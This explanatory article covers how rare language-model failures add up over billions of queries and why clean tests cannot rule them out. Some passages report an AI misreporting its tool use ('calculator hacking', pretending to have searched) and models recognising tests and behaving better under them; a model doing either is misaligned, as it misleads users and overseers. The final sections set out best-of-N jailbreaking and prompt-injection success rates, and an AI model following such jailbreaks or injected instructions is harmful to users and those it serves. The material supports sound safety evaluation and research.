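# How deployment scale and repeated attempts turn rare AI failures into near-certain ones

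## How a small failure probability adds up over many queries

A large language model is a program that writes text in reply to text. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train their models to help users but decline certain requests, such as those for instructions on making a chemical weapon. The training works most of the time, and developers test how often it fails before releasing a model. A typical evaluation set contains hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day, according to *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025). A failure too rare to appear in the test can therefore happen many times in the first week of use, and a single user can also encounter it by asking repeatedly.

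### Why one query can get two different answers

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, the software turns the scores into probabilities, and a random draw based on those probabilities picks the next token. The model then repeats the process with that token added to the text. Because of this random drawing, called sampling, a model can refuse a query once and answer the same query later, even if nothing has changed in between.

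Temperature controls how randomly a model picks each token. As Real Python explains, the software divides every token's score by the temperature before converting the scores to probabilities, so a high temperature flattens the distribution and gives unlikely tokens a better chance. Suppose there are only two possible first tokens, and at temperature 1 the one that begins a refusal has a probability of 99.9% and the one that begins an answer has 0.1%. At temperature 2, the odds of 999 to 1 against an answer shrink to their square root, about 32 to 1, and the probability of an answer rises to roughly 3%. At temperature 0.5, the odds are squared, so the probability of an answer falls to about one in a million.

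At temperature 0 the software always takes the most probable token, but the same prompt can still produce different outputs. According to Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the main cause is server load. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the result depends slightly on the order of the additions, which changes with how many other requests the server is handling. That small difference can change which of two almost equally probable tokens is chosen. Real Python reports that Anthropic's API rejects any temperature except 1.0 on models released after Claude Opus 4.6, so users of those models cannot lower it.

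Whether a model refuses a harmful request can change from one run to the next. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful requests to four models, twenty times each, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures from 0 to 1. Another language model labeled the replies as refusal, partial help or compliance. Depending on the model, 18 to 28% of the requests got more than one label across the twenty runs. Many of those changes were between refusal and partial help, so counting partial help as refusal lowered the average share from 24.9% to 11.4%. All four models were small (7 to 12 billion parameters), so the percentages may not apply to the largest commercial systems.

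The model that sorted the replies is a judge, meaning a person or model that decides whether an output counts as a failure. Judges make mistakes. Larsen ran two of them on the same 35,005 replies and they agreed on 89.1%; one judge occasionally gave different labels to identical replies. Such mistakes can ruin the estimate for rare failures, though they matter less for common ones. If the true failure rate is one in a million and a judge wrongly flags one reply in a thousand, false alarms will outnumber real failures by about a thousand to one.

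A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what its developers trained it to refuse. Because a model's outputs are sampled, the same jailbreak can fail on one attempt and work on another. Jones and colleagues found that jailbreaks that look ineffective still produce harmful output a small fraction of the time if repeated often enough. They define a query's elicitation probability as the share of its sampled outputs that show a given behaviour.

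Refusals can also come from outside the model. Anthropic's *What’s new in Claude Opus 5.5* describes separate safety classifiers, programs that screen for areas such as biology and cybersecurity and can make the service decline a request. The failure probability that matters to the public is that of the whole system, including the classifiers.

### The formula

Let p, the per-query failure probability, be the chance that one output to one query shows the unwanted behaviour. The query passes without a failure with probability 1 − p. If n queries are independent, meaning that the outcome of one has no bearing on the others, all n pass with probability (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. What remains is the chance of at least one failure:

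P(at least one failure) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

Jones and colleagues call this the aggregate risk when each of the n queries gets a single answer. For small p there is a simpler form. The natural logarithm of 1 − p is then almost exactly −p, so (1 − p)^n is close to e^(−np), and

P(at least one failure) ≈ 1 − e^(−np)

The approximation is very good. When p is one in a thousand and there are a thousand queries, the exact probability is 63.23% and the approximate one is 63.21%.

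The product np is the expected number of failures, because each query contributes p failures on average. When np = 1, the chance of at least one failure is about 63% (1 − 1/e). It is not 100%, as people often guess, because one is the average number of failures over many hypothetical deployments. About 37% of those deployments would have no failures, another 37% exactly one, and the remaining 26% two or more.

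The table gives the chance of at least one failure, with the expected count in brackets.

| p | n = 1 thousand | n = 1 million | n = 1 billion | n = 10 billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in a thousand | 63% (1) | ~100% (1,000) | ~100% (1 million) | ~100% (10 million) |
| 1 in a million | 0.1% (0.001) | 63% (1) | ~100% (1,000) | ~100% (10,000) |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.001% (0.00001) | 1% (0.01) | 99.995% (10) | ~100% (100) |
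| 1 in a billion | 0.0001% (0.000001) | 0.1% (0.001) | 63% (1) | 99.995% (10) |

While the expected number of failures, np, stays well below 1, the chance of at least one failure is roughly np, so ten times the queries means nearly ten times the risk. By the time np reaches 3, the chance is already 95%. It goes from "probably won't happen" to "almost certainly will" as n grows by a factor of about a hundred, and a successful product's usage can grow by more than that between a beta test and general release.

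The right-hand columns are realistic. Digital Trends' *OpenAI lifts the lid on ChatGPT’s daily prompt count* reports that ChatGPT was handling more than 2.5 billion prompts a day, up from 1 billion in December 2024. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* dates that volume to mid-2025 and adds that more than 700 million people used the service weekly, which works out to about 25 messages per person per week. At a failure rate of one in a million, a typical user would wait about 770 years for a failure, while the service as a whole would produce 2,500 every day. This difference helps explain why a product can seem entirely reliable to nearly everyone who uses it and still produce incidents steadily.

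### What goes into p

Estimating the number of failures over many queries takes only a simple multiplication, but the result depends on what counts as a failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) treats each answer as a Bernoulli trial (a single event that either happens or doesn't, with a fixed probability) and multiplies the measured failure rate by the expected query volume. The rates come from 90 safety-related prompts, each repeated 100 times per model at temperature 0. Broadwater then varied the definition of failure for two of the models, Gemma 3N E4B and GPT-OSS-20B. Counting only harmful outputs, the estimates per 100,000 queries were 5,361 failures for Gemma and 1,262 for GPT-OSS. Adding replies that merely failed to refuse raised them to 19,504 and 1,715. Adding gibberish as well did not change Gemma's figure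 but raised that of GPT-OSS to 7,821. Gemma's estimated failure count was therefore about four, eleven or two and a half times that of GPT-OSS, depending on the definition.

These counts would hold only if every query in a deployment resembled Broadwater's risky prompts. Most real queries don't, so the p in the formula should be the average failure probability over real traffic.

The number of failures at scale also depends on how severe an error must be to count. *ERRORQUAKE* (2026) grades the errors of open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) by severity and scales the counts to a million queries. For Mistral Small 4, it estimates about 155,000 errors at severity 1.5 or above, but only 250 at 4.0 or above. The second estimate is much less reliable because the test set has about four thousand queries, so 250 per million corresponds to a single observed error.

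### Many users, or one persistent attacker

So far p has been the same for every query. In reality it varies, and whether that matters depends on how the trials accumulate.

In the first case, many users each ask one question, and nobody is trying to cause a failure. Each query is a random draw from the traffic and has its own failure probability, p. The chance that a randomly drawn query fails is the mean of p over the queries the model receives. With n independent draws, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − mean)^n. This depends on the mean of p but not on how p varies between queries. The aggregate risk is the same whether every query has a one-in-a-million chance of failing or one query in a million always fails.

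The mean failure rate is also fairly easy to estimate when failures are common. *SORRY-Bench* (2024), a benchmark of refusals, found no significant variation in overall refusal behaviour across three repeated runs of 26 models. This is consistent with Larsen's result, because some prompts can change from refusal to compliance while others change the opposite way, leaving the total almost the same.

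Now take one attacker who sends the same request N times. The attacker is stuck with whatever p that request has, and succeeds at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N. Averaging this over many possible requests does not give the same answer as putting the mean into the formula. Suppose the mean is 1% and the attacker makes 100 attempts:

- If every request has p = 1%, the attacker succeeds 63% of the time.
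- If one request in ten has p = 10% and the others are never answered, the average success rate is 10%.
- If one request in a hundred always succeeds and the others never do, it is 1%, and the first attempt settles the matter.

A hundred fresh queries would give 63% in all three cases. For a given mean, any spread in p lowers the average success of retries, because extra attempts are wasted on requests that would have succeeded anyway or never will. (The chance that all N attempts fail, (1 − p)^N, is a convex function of p, so its average is at least as large as its value at the mean.) The shape of the spread also determines how the average rises with N, and in many experiments that rise follows a power law.

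The chance of compliance varies widely between real requests. At every temperature Larsen tried, the models complied with at least 3.0% of requests on average. If that 3% had applied equally to each request, about 46% of request-model pairs would have produced compliance at least once in twenty tries. Only 13% did (454 of 3,504). Among those 454, the median expected number of queries to a first success was two. Much of the instability came from requests for copyrighted text, where it is unclear whether answering counts as harm. None of the fifteen prompts about self-harm fell below Larsen's threshold for stability. Twenty tries are too few to distinguish a request that never succeeds from one that succeeds once in 1,000 tries, and that difference would matter to a patient attacker.

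Errors cluster in the same way. In *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026), all 34 models answered the worst test question incorrectly, and 33 of them made a high-risk error. Retrying that question, or even switching to another model, would mostly reproduce the mistake.

Retries can still do harm. Howard, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, took prompts that seven models refused at temperature 0 and sampled ten replies to each at temperature 2.0. A single sample was still a coherent refusal 91.9% of the time on average. Yet for 14.5 to 38% of the prompts, depending on the model, at least one of the ten replies was a coherent non-refusal. Some of the prompts were benign, so these figures aren't rates of harm, and temperature 2.0 is unusually high. They do show that an attacker with ten tries can be much more likely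 to get a non-refusal than the single-sample rate suggests. An attacker who can choose among requests does better still by looking for the few with a high p.

### When one failure is enough

These formulas assume that trials are independent and that p is constant. Broadwater describes independence as a practical approximation and notes that shared model state or temporary server conditions can make outputs fail together. The expected number of failures is still np when failures cluster, provided p is the average failure probability. But the chance of at least one failure can be lower or higher than the formula gives if the assumptions don't hold.

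Whether the expected number of failures or the chance of at least one matters more depends on the harm. If a model gives wrong advice about a medicine, each failure hurts a different person, so the number matters more. Halving p in a deployment with 1,000 expected failures spares 500 people, even though the chance of at least one failure stays at practically 100%. If a model releases instructions for a weapon, the first failure may do most of the damage, because the recipient can copy and share them. Jones and colleagues have such cases in mind when they warn that a single failure can be catastrophic, which is why they use the riskiest queries in a small test to forecast the riskiest in a deployment.

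*RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models, treats ordinary and severe failures differently. It prices ordinary failures as an expected cost per request, but caps the probability of severe ones. Large deployments require strict caps. To keep the chance of even one severe failure below 1% over a billion queries, the failure probability per query has to be below about one in 100 billion, and a test of a few thousand queries cannot come close to confirming a rate that low directly.

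## What clean tests can show about a deployment of billions of queries

Suppose a developer sends a model 1,000 test queries and sees no failures. The probability of failure per query, p, may be close to zero, but a model with a p of one in a thousand would also pass this test 37% of the time, and one with a p of two in a thousand would pass 14% of the time. A clean test rules out only values of p that would have made a clean result very unlikely.

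### The rule of three

As with deployment queries, m independent tests all pass with probability (1 − p)^m. Statisticians usually count a result as unlikely when its probability is below 5%. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 gives the largest p that is still compatible with a clean test:

(1 − p)^m = 0.05

m × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/m

The last step again replaces ln(1 − p) with −p. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. After m independent tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on p is about 3/m. For 1,000 tests, the rule gives 0.3%, and the exact bound is 0.299%.

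The 95% means that if p were above the bound, fewer than 5% of such tests would come out clean. It does not mean that p has a 95% chance of being below the bound. The 3 changes with the confidence level, but not by much. It becomes 4.6 at 99% confidence and 0.7 at 50%.

After 1,000 clean tests, p could still be as high as 0.3%, which would mean 3 million failures in a billion queries. The same results are also consistent with zero failures. The expected number of failures in a billion queries is below one only if p is under one in a billion, and showing that takes about 3 billion clean tests, or three for every query in the deployment. This ratio is the same at any scale. A developer who wants 99% assurance against a single failure needs a bound a hundred times lower, which takes about 300 clean tests for every query.

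| Clean tests | 95% upper bound on p | Failures this allows in a billion queries | Chance of catching a 1-in-100-million failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 3 in a thousand | 3 million | 0.001% |
| 100,000 | 3 in 100,000 | 30,000 | 0.1% |
| 1 million | 3 in a million | 3,000 | 1% |
| 100 million | 3 in 100 million | 30 | 63% |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 | ~100% |

For the last column, suppose p is one in 100 million. A million tests, far more than most evaluations contain, would have about a 1% chance of showing the failure. Ten billion queries, about as many as ChatGPT handled every four days in mid-2025, would produce about 100 failures.

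Seeing one failure instead of none raises the upper bound on p only from 3/m to about 4.7/m, but still leaves p very uncertain. *ERRORQUAKE*'s estimate of 250 severe errors per million queries, for example, is based on a single error and is compatible with a true rate anywhere from roughly 13 to 1,200 per million.

Bayesian statistics can combine test results with what a developer already believed about the failure rate p. If every value of p between 0 and 1 seemed equally likely before the test, the probability that the next n queries all pass after m clean tests is (m + 1)/(m + n + 1). This is about 50% when n equals m, but about one in a million for 1,000 tests and a billion queries. The starting assumption is harsh, and experience with earlier models may justify a more favorable one, but then nearly all the confidence comes from that earlier belief. A model with a p of one in a million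 passes 1,000 tests 99.9% of the time, and a model with a p of one in a billion passes them 99.9999% of the time. A clean result therefore barely helps to tell the two apart, although in a billion queries the first would fail about 1,000 times and the second about once.

The rule also assumes that the test queries are a random sample of what users will ask. Sending one query 1,000 times bounds the elicitation probability of that query only. The rule further assumes that the judge detects every failure. If the judge misses half of them, the bound doubles to 6/m.

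### Aircraft, reactors and self-driving cars

Engineers ran into this limit long before language models. In 1993, Butler and Finelli of NASA applied the same formula, 1 − (1 − p)^n, to software that controls machines such as aircraft and nuclear reactors, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Their example was a system whose probability of failing during a ten-hour mission must be at most one in a billion. At that rate, a single copy on test would run for an average of ten billion hours, or 1,141,550 years, before failing. With 10,000 copies, the expected wait for the first failure is still 114 years, and Butler and Finelli add that one observed failure is too few for a reliable estimate.

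They also looked for shortcuts, such as recording how the failure rate falls as programmers fix bugs and extending the trend. For one program in their data, the trend implied that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

Another shortcut is redundancy. Three separately written programs compute each answer, and the system fails only if at least two are wrong. If each program fails on one input in a million and the failures are independent, the system fails on about three inputs in a trillion. But in an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of a program ran on a million inputs and failed together much more often than independence predicts. Proving that joint failures are rare enough takes as much testing as proving that a single program is equally reliable. The same problem arises when a developer puts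 a safety classifier in front of a language model. Multiplying their failure rates is valid only if queries that get past the classifier are no more likely than other queries to make the model fail.

Butler and Finelli did find one case in which testing works: a system that receives inputs rarely and that engineers can test quickly. If a test takes a tenth of a second and real inputs arrive once a month, the expected test time falls to 16 days. A popular language model, by contrast, receives inputs constantly and answers test queries on the same sort of hardware as real ones. Running 3 billion tests therefore takes about as much computing as giving 3 billion real answers, and someone or something still has to judge every test reply.

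Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, studied the same problem because some civil aircraft equipment was required to fail less than once in a billion hours. They concluded that nobody had a way to validate such figures for complex software. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, found that this was still true and that some requirements had become stricter. The protection system of the British reactor Sizewell B had been required to fail at most once in ten million times it was called on, while the figure for a newer British reactor design was one in a billion.

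Littlewood and Strigini argued that the lowest failure rate anyone can prove depends on the system and on how much evidence its makers can feasibly collect. They rejected the fixed limit that other writers had credited to them, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. Faster computers had already made much longer tests possible. With such tests, the remaining doubts are whether the test setup is realistic and whether the procedure for recognising failures is right. A very long test of a language model would face the same problems. Where the evidence falls short, Littlewood and Strigini saw three honest choices: using the system with limited confidence, not using it, or setting a less strict requirement and defending it openly as a decision about acceptable risk.

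Self-driving cars made the problem familiar outside engineering. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* describes a calculation by researchers at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, who found that cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, a rate of at most 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. This is the rule of three, since 3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million is about 275 million. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

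Measuring a rate takes far more driving than setting an upper limit on it. The random error in a count of k events is about the square root of k, so an estimate accurate to within 20%, at 95% confidence, needs about 96 deaths. At 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, that takes 8.8 billion miles of driving. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock put the distance needed to demonstrate reliability at hundreds of millions to hundreds of billions of miles, depending on the claim. The test fleets of the time would have needed tens or hundreds of years to drive that far. They concluded that test driving alone could not establish safety with respect to deaths and injuries before the cars went on sale.

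### From a small percentage to a large count

Language models reach these volumes in ordinary use. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users in October 2025, according to *OpenAI data reveals 0.15% of ChatGPT users express suicidal thoughts* (Çelebi, 2025). Developers also run models inside their own companies as agents, which carry out tasks by calling tools to run commands, edit files and search the web. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) drew on about 120,000 runs of coding agents by OpenAI's own employees, a sample of only part of the company's internal traffic. One run can involve hundreds of tool calls. If the average were 200, the sample would contain 24 million calls, and a failure with a one-in-a-million chance per call would occur about 24 times, before counting any use by outside customers.

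A small percentage can also become a large count when it measures something other than failures. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated the share of users who show signs of distress. The table converts these shares into numbers of people, assuming 800 million weekly users.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | People per week | Share of messages |
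| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

The Australian Psychological Society reports the same counts for the first two rows. For suicide, the share of messages includes implicit signs, but the share of users includes only explicit ones. The categories overlap, so the rows should not be added.

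These people may be in distress, but ChatGPT has not necessarily failed them. Counting failures would also require the share of replies to these people that go wrong, which OpenAI did not publish. It published a relative change instead. An update to the default model, which OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) dates to October 3, cut the rate of replies that fell short of the company's guidelines by 65 to 80%, depending on the area. A 65% cut could be a fall from 10% to 3.5% or from 0.1% to 0.035%, and the number of people affected would differ a hundredfold.

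OpenAI did give absolute scores for a test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, where the new model complied with the guidelines 91% of the time and its predecessor 77%. Applying the remaining 9% to 1.2 million people would produce a meaningless number, because OpenAI chose these conversations for their likelihood of provoking bad replies. It warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary traffic.

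Even the counts of people are uncertain. As OpenAI points out, a test for a rare condition can flag more healthy people than sick ones. If 0.07% of users show signs of psychosis or mania, a detector that wrongly flags 0.1% of the others would raise more false alarms than true ones. Clinicians who rated the model's replies agreed with one another only 71 to 77% of the time, so the standard for judging which replies are failures is also imperfect.

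Williams and colleagues report absolute failure rates for a later model, GPT-5.4. Per 100,000 replies, they found 3.7 that gave unsafe help with self-harm or suicide, 5.2 that reinforced delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs, and 32.1 that encouraged unhealthy dependence on the model. These rates can't be meaningfully combined with the 2025 figures, because the two sets come from different models, months and definitions. For example, about 30 messages in 100,000 showed signs of emotional attachment in 2025, so 32.1 failures per 100,000 would mean more bad replies than there were such messages. The later rates also cover only part of ChatGPT's traffic, so multiplying them by all of ChatGPT's messages wouldn't give a valid total either.

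### Forecasting failure rates before release

Williams and colleagues at OpenAI collected these rates to test a method for predicting them. They pick user messages at random from real conversations with an older model, keep each conversation up to that message, and have the new model write the next reply. Another model then checks each reply for 20 categories of misbehaviour, from sexual content to lying about tool use. The share of replies in each category is the forecast. After the release, they test the forecast by using the same checking model to label the new model's real replies.

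The sample included about 700,000 conversations with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 with each of three earlier models. It left out business customers, programmers who use the models through OpenAI's API, conversations with attached files, and users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The rates therefore describe only the remaining traffic, and people who misuse the service may be more common in the traffic that was left out.

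The forecasts were close for most categories. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 per 100,000 would typically be forecast as about 15 or 7. When the rate of a type of forbidden content rose or fell by at least a factor of 1.5 from one model to the next, Williams and colleagues predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's usual test, made up of prompts that had caused trouble before, gave the correct direction in 7 of the 13.

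For GPT-5.4, however, simply assuming that the new model would fail as often as the last one worked about as well overall as the simulation. The simulation was closer to the truth in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was no better. It helped mainly where failure rates had changed. It was closer in eight of the 11 categories whose rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, and in three of the other nine.

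The team registered a first set of forecasts on March 6, 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out, then improved the method and registered a second set on April 20, when the model had been in use for weeks. Nobody on the team had looked at the real failure rates by then, so those rates could not have influenced the forecasts. The team later corrected two errors in the comparison figures, and both corrections made the simulation look worse.

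The large forecasting errors matter most for safety. The worst was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Forecasts for GPT-5.4 were also too low by more than a factor of two for extremism, emotional reliance, fabricated facts and claims of real-world experience. A developer who relied on these five forecasts would have expected fewer failures than users met.

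Much of this error seems fixable. When the team had GPT-5.4 answer conversations from its own deployment, the results should have matched the real rates. In several categories they didn't, so the test setup must have differed from the live service. Williams and colleagues estimate that without that difference, the largest error would have been about a factor of 2.5. They suspect the main cause was the software they used to generate the replies, and they have since changed it.

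Using real conversations also helps keep a model from recognising that it is being tested. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it will in use, and the rule of three would then bound the failure rate in tests, not in use, however many tests are run. OpenAI reports that when GPT-5.2 was asked to classify conversations as tests or real use, it labelled at least 98.9% of those from each type of standard evaluation as tests. It labelled only 5.1% of simulated traffic as tests, about the same as the 5.4% for real traffic.

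Outsiders can try a weaker version of this exercise using public chats. Williams and colleagues repeated it with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public dataset collected in 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, but the estimates were still accurate enough to tell common failures from uncommon ones.

The rarest failure the method can detect depends on whether anyone is looking for it. For known types of misbehaviour, OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure rates below 1 in 200,000 messages. A single failure among 200,000 conversations would give this rate, which is probably where the figure comes from. At that rate, a billion messages would contain 5,000 failures.

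New types of misbehaviour have to be more common than known ones before a search will reliably find them. Williams and colleagues searched about 700,000 real replies from GPT-5.4 after its release. They assumed that they would spot any new type that appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new types. To keep the chance of missing any of them below 5%, the chance of missing each one has to be below 0.5%, which requires about 20 expected cases, or roughly 1 in 35,000 replies. For a failure that the judge can already recognise, the rule of three applies and gives a bound nearly seven times lower. The search found no new type, but one that occurs just under once in 35,000 replies could still appear about 28,000 times in a billion.

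The best evidence that the search works comes from calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues found afterward that their search of simulated replies would have discovered it before that model's release. But calculator hacking was fairly common, so this is only weak evidence that the search would find rarer failures.

A sample of a million conversations would probably miss a catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million. It has about a 10% chance of containing one, while a billion conversations would produce about 100. For such failures, Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more heavily where trouble is likely and then correcting for the bias, which is the idea behind importance sampling. Jones and colleagues extrapolate from the highest elicitation probabilities in a small test. If a failure arises only when users start working with a new tool,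 conversations from before the tool existed may not contain anything that would trigger it, however they are sampled.

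## Repeated attempts by one attacker: the best-of-N experiments

Researchers use best-of-N experiments to study an attacker who wants the model to fail and keeps trying until it does, a case that a sample of ordinary conversations reveals little about. The attacker makes N attempts at one request and needs only one to work. Researchers report the attack success rate at N (ASR@N), the share of harmful requests that succeed at least once in N attempts.

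### Computing ASR@N from recorded attempts

The simplest way to measure ASR@100 is to make 100 attempts at each request and see which requests ever succeed. This wastes information, because a request that succeeded once counts the same as one that succeeded fifty times. A better way is to make M attempts at each request, where M is at least N, and count the successes, c. The tester then works out how often a random selection of N of those M attempts would include a success. There are C(M, N) ways to choose N attempts out of M, and C(M − c, N) of them contain only failures, so the estimate for one request is

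1 − C(M − c, N)/C(M, N)

ASR@N is the average of this estimate over all requests. *Depth, Not Breadth* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula with 100 attempts per request. If 2 of the 100 attempts succeed, for example, the estimate for N = 10 is 1 − (90 × 89)/(100 × 99), or about 19%. If fewer than N attempts fail, every selection of N includes a success and the estimate is 100%.

Substituting the measured rate c/M for p in 1 − (1 − p)^N gives estimates that are too low on average. Suppose p is 1% and both M and N are 100, so the true chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 63%. If the record contains no successes, both methods give zero. If it contains one, the counting formula gives 100% and the substitution gives 63%. Over many such requests, the counting formula averages the correct 63%, while the substitution averages about 47%.

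The counting formula is unbiased only if the tester fixes M in advance. If the tester stops at the first success, every successful record ends with its only success, and the formula overstates the rate for small N. The formula also cannot estimate the rate for more than M attempts, so any claim about a million attempts based on a thousand is an extrapolation.

### Ten thousand attempts at 159 requests

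Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) ran the founding experiment, described in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*. They took 159 requests from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests for testing models. A program altered each request at random while keeping it intelligible, sent it to the model at temperature 1, and had GPT-4o judge the reply. The program repeated this with a new alteration until GPT-4o flagged a reply or the request had been tried 10,000 times.

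Each run ended at the first flagged reply, so a model could produce at most 159 flagged replies per experiment, few enough to check by hand. The researchers reviewed them all and counted a reply as a success if it gave information relevant to the harmful request, even if the information was incomplete. They say most of the successes were comprehensive.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with one of the 159 requests (0.6%) when each was made once in plain form. With 10,000 altered attempts per request, it complied with 78% of the requests.

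| Model | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 10,000 attempts | Total cost, 100 attempts | Total cost, 10,000 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 49% | 74% | 89% | $9 | $866 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 41% | 63% | 78% | $14 | $1,352 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 66% | 85% | 92% | $13 | $1,311 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 18% | 42% | 64% | $22 | $2,167 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 11% | 30% | 50% | $34 | $3,428 |

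The costs include the judge, which made up 95% of the total for the cheapest models, so an attacker with a cheaper way to recognise success would pay much less. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the first 100 attempts add 41 percentage points to the success rate for $14, while the next 9,900 add only 37 for about $1,340. The results are for 2024 models, which the developers have since replaced. The researchers switched off an optional safety filter on the Gemini models because an attacker would do the same.

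If every request had the same chance of success per attempt, a success rate of 41% after 100 attempts would rise to 99.5% after 1,000. The actual rate was 63%, because the easy requests succeed early and the remaining ones are harder. The same requests tend to be hard for different models. When Hughes and colleagues ranked the requests by how many attempts each one took, the rankings for most pairs of models had a correlation of 0.6 to 0.8.

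The figures for 100 and 1,000 attempts are probably somewhat too high. Hughes and colleagues estimated them by repeatedly shuffling the record of each run, but each successful run had stopped at its first success. A request that first succeeded on attempt 400 therefore counts as having a 25% chance of success within 100 attempts, although the run had no success in its first 100. For a request with a true p of 1%, this method would give an average of about 85% at 100 attempts instead of 63%. The figures for 10,000 attempts, the maximum, don't have this problem.

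### What the random changes add

Some of the success comes from repetition alone. To measure how much altering the requests added, Hughes and colleagues also sent each request 500 times unaltered. On Gemini 1.5 Pro, altered requests succeeded 3.5 times as often, 24% against about 7%. The gains were 3.5-fold for GPT-4o and 22-fold for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The paper's text gives these last two figures the other way round, but the success rates in its cost table suggest that this is a mistake.

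At temperature 0, repeating an unaltered request barely raised the success rate on any model except Gemini 1.5 Pro. Altered requests still worked at that temperature. After 10,000 attempts, their success rate was only 0.7 percentage points lower than at temperature 1 for Claude 3 Opus, but 27.7 points lower for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Setting the temperature to 0 would therefore remove only part of the randomness that the attacker exploits.

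A prompt that has worked once usually fails the next time. Hughes and colleagues put the chance that it works again at about 20% in their introduction, but their detailed results give 30% for text, 25% for images and 15% for speech. For text, it ranged from 15% on Gemini 1.5 Pro to 46% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For requests that took hundreds of tries, these rates are far higher than an ordinary attempt's chance of success, so the search finds some unusually effective prompts as well as some that succeed by luck. Reported jailbreaks are also hard to confirm when they work so inconsistently. If a jailbreak works 20% of the time, a developer who re-runs it once has an 80% chance of not reproducing it, and one who re-runs it ten times still has an 11% chance of never reproducing it.

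ASR@N also depends on the kind of attempt. When the researchers combined the random changes with another known technique, they needed only a few hundred attempts on Claude 3.5 Sonnet to reach the success rate that had previously taken 6,000. Defences can lower ASR@N. After 10,000 attempts, the success rate was 94% on a small Llama model and 52% on a similar one with an open-source defence called circuit breakers. That is much better for a single user, but an attacker with a list of requests would still get answers to about half of them.

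### Hidden instructions and newer models

Many of the newer figures on attack success by number of attempts concern prompt injection, in which an attacker hides an instruction in something an AI agent will read, such as an email or a web page. An attempt succeeds if the agent follows the hidden instruction, and ASR@N here is the share of test scenarios in which at least one of N attempts succeeds.

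According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals but still falls*, a single strong attack on Claude Opus 4.5 worked 4.7% of the time in a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan. The success rate rose to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with 100. If attacks had the same chance of working in every scenario, those rates would have been 38% and 99%, so here too the successes cluster. Rates for rivals such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 went as high as 92%. Anthropic explains in its system card for Opus 4.5 (a November 2025 report on the model's tests) that Gray Swan selected attacks that had already worked on several models, so they were far stronger than average.

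Anthropic also uses Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that adapts to what it learns, and gives it up to 200 attempts per scenario. The figures below come from the Opus 4.5 card and, for Opus 4.6, from VentureBeat's account of the February 2026 card. All are for models using extended thinking, which means they reason at length before acting.

| Model and setting | Extra safeguards | 1 attempt | 200 attempts |
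| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sonnet 4.5, coding | No | 17.7% | 70.0% |
| Opus 4.5, coding | No | 0.3% | 10.0% |
| Opus 4.6, coding | No | 0% | 0% |
| Sonnet 4.5, computer use | No | 14.2% | 85.7% |
| Sonnet 4.5, computer use | Yes | 9.1% | 92.9% |
| Opus 4.5, computer use | No | 0% | 0% |
| Opus 4.6, computer use | No | 17.8% | 78.6% |

For Opus 4.6 in computer use, safeguards lowered the attack success rate at 200 attempts to 57.1%. For Sonnet 4.5, they cut the single-attempt rate by a third, but the rate at 200 attempts was slightly higher with them than without. That increase is probably due to one scenario, since the percentages fit 12 and 13 successes out of 14.

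Opus 4.6 looks much worse than Opus 4.5 at resisting attacks during computer use, but this may be due more to a change in the attacker than in the model. After Opus 4.5 resisted every attack in that test, Anthropic announced that it would develop stronger attacks. A success rate of zero at 200 attempts means only that this attacker didn't succeed in these scenarios.

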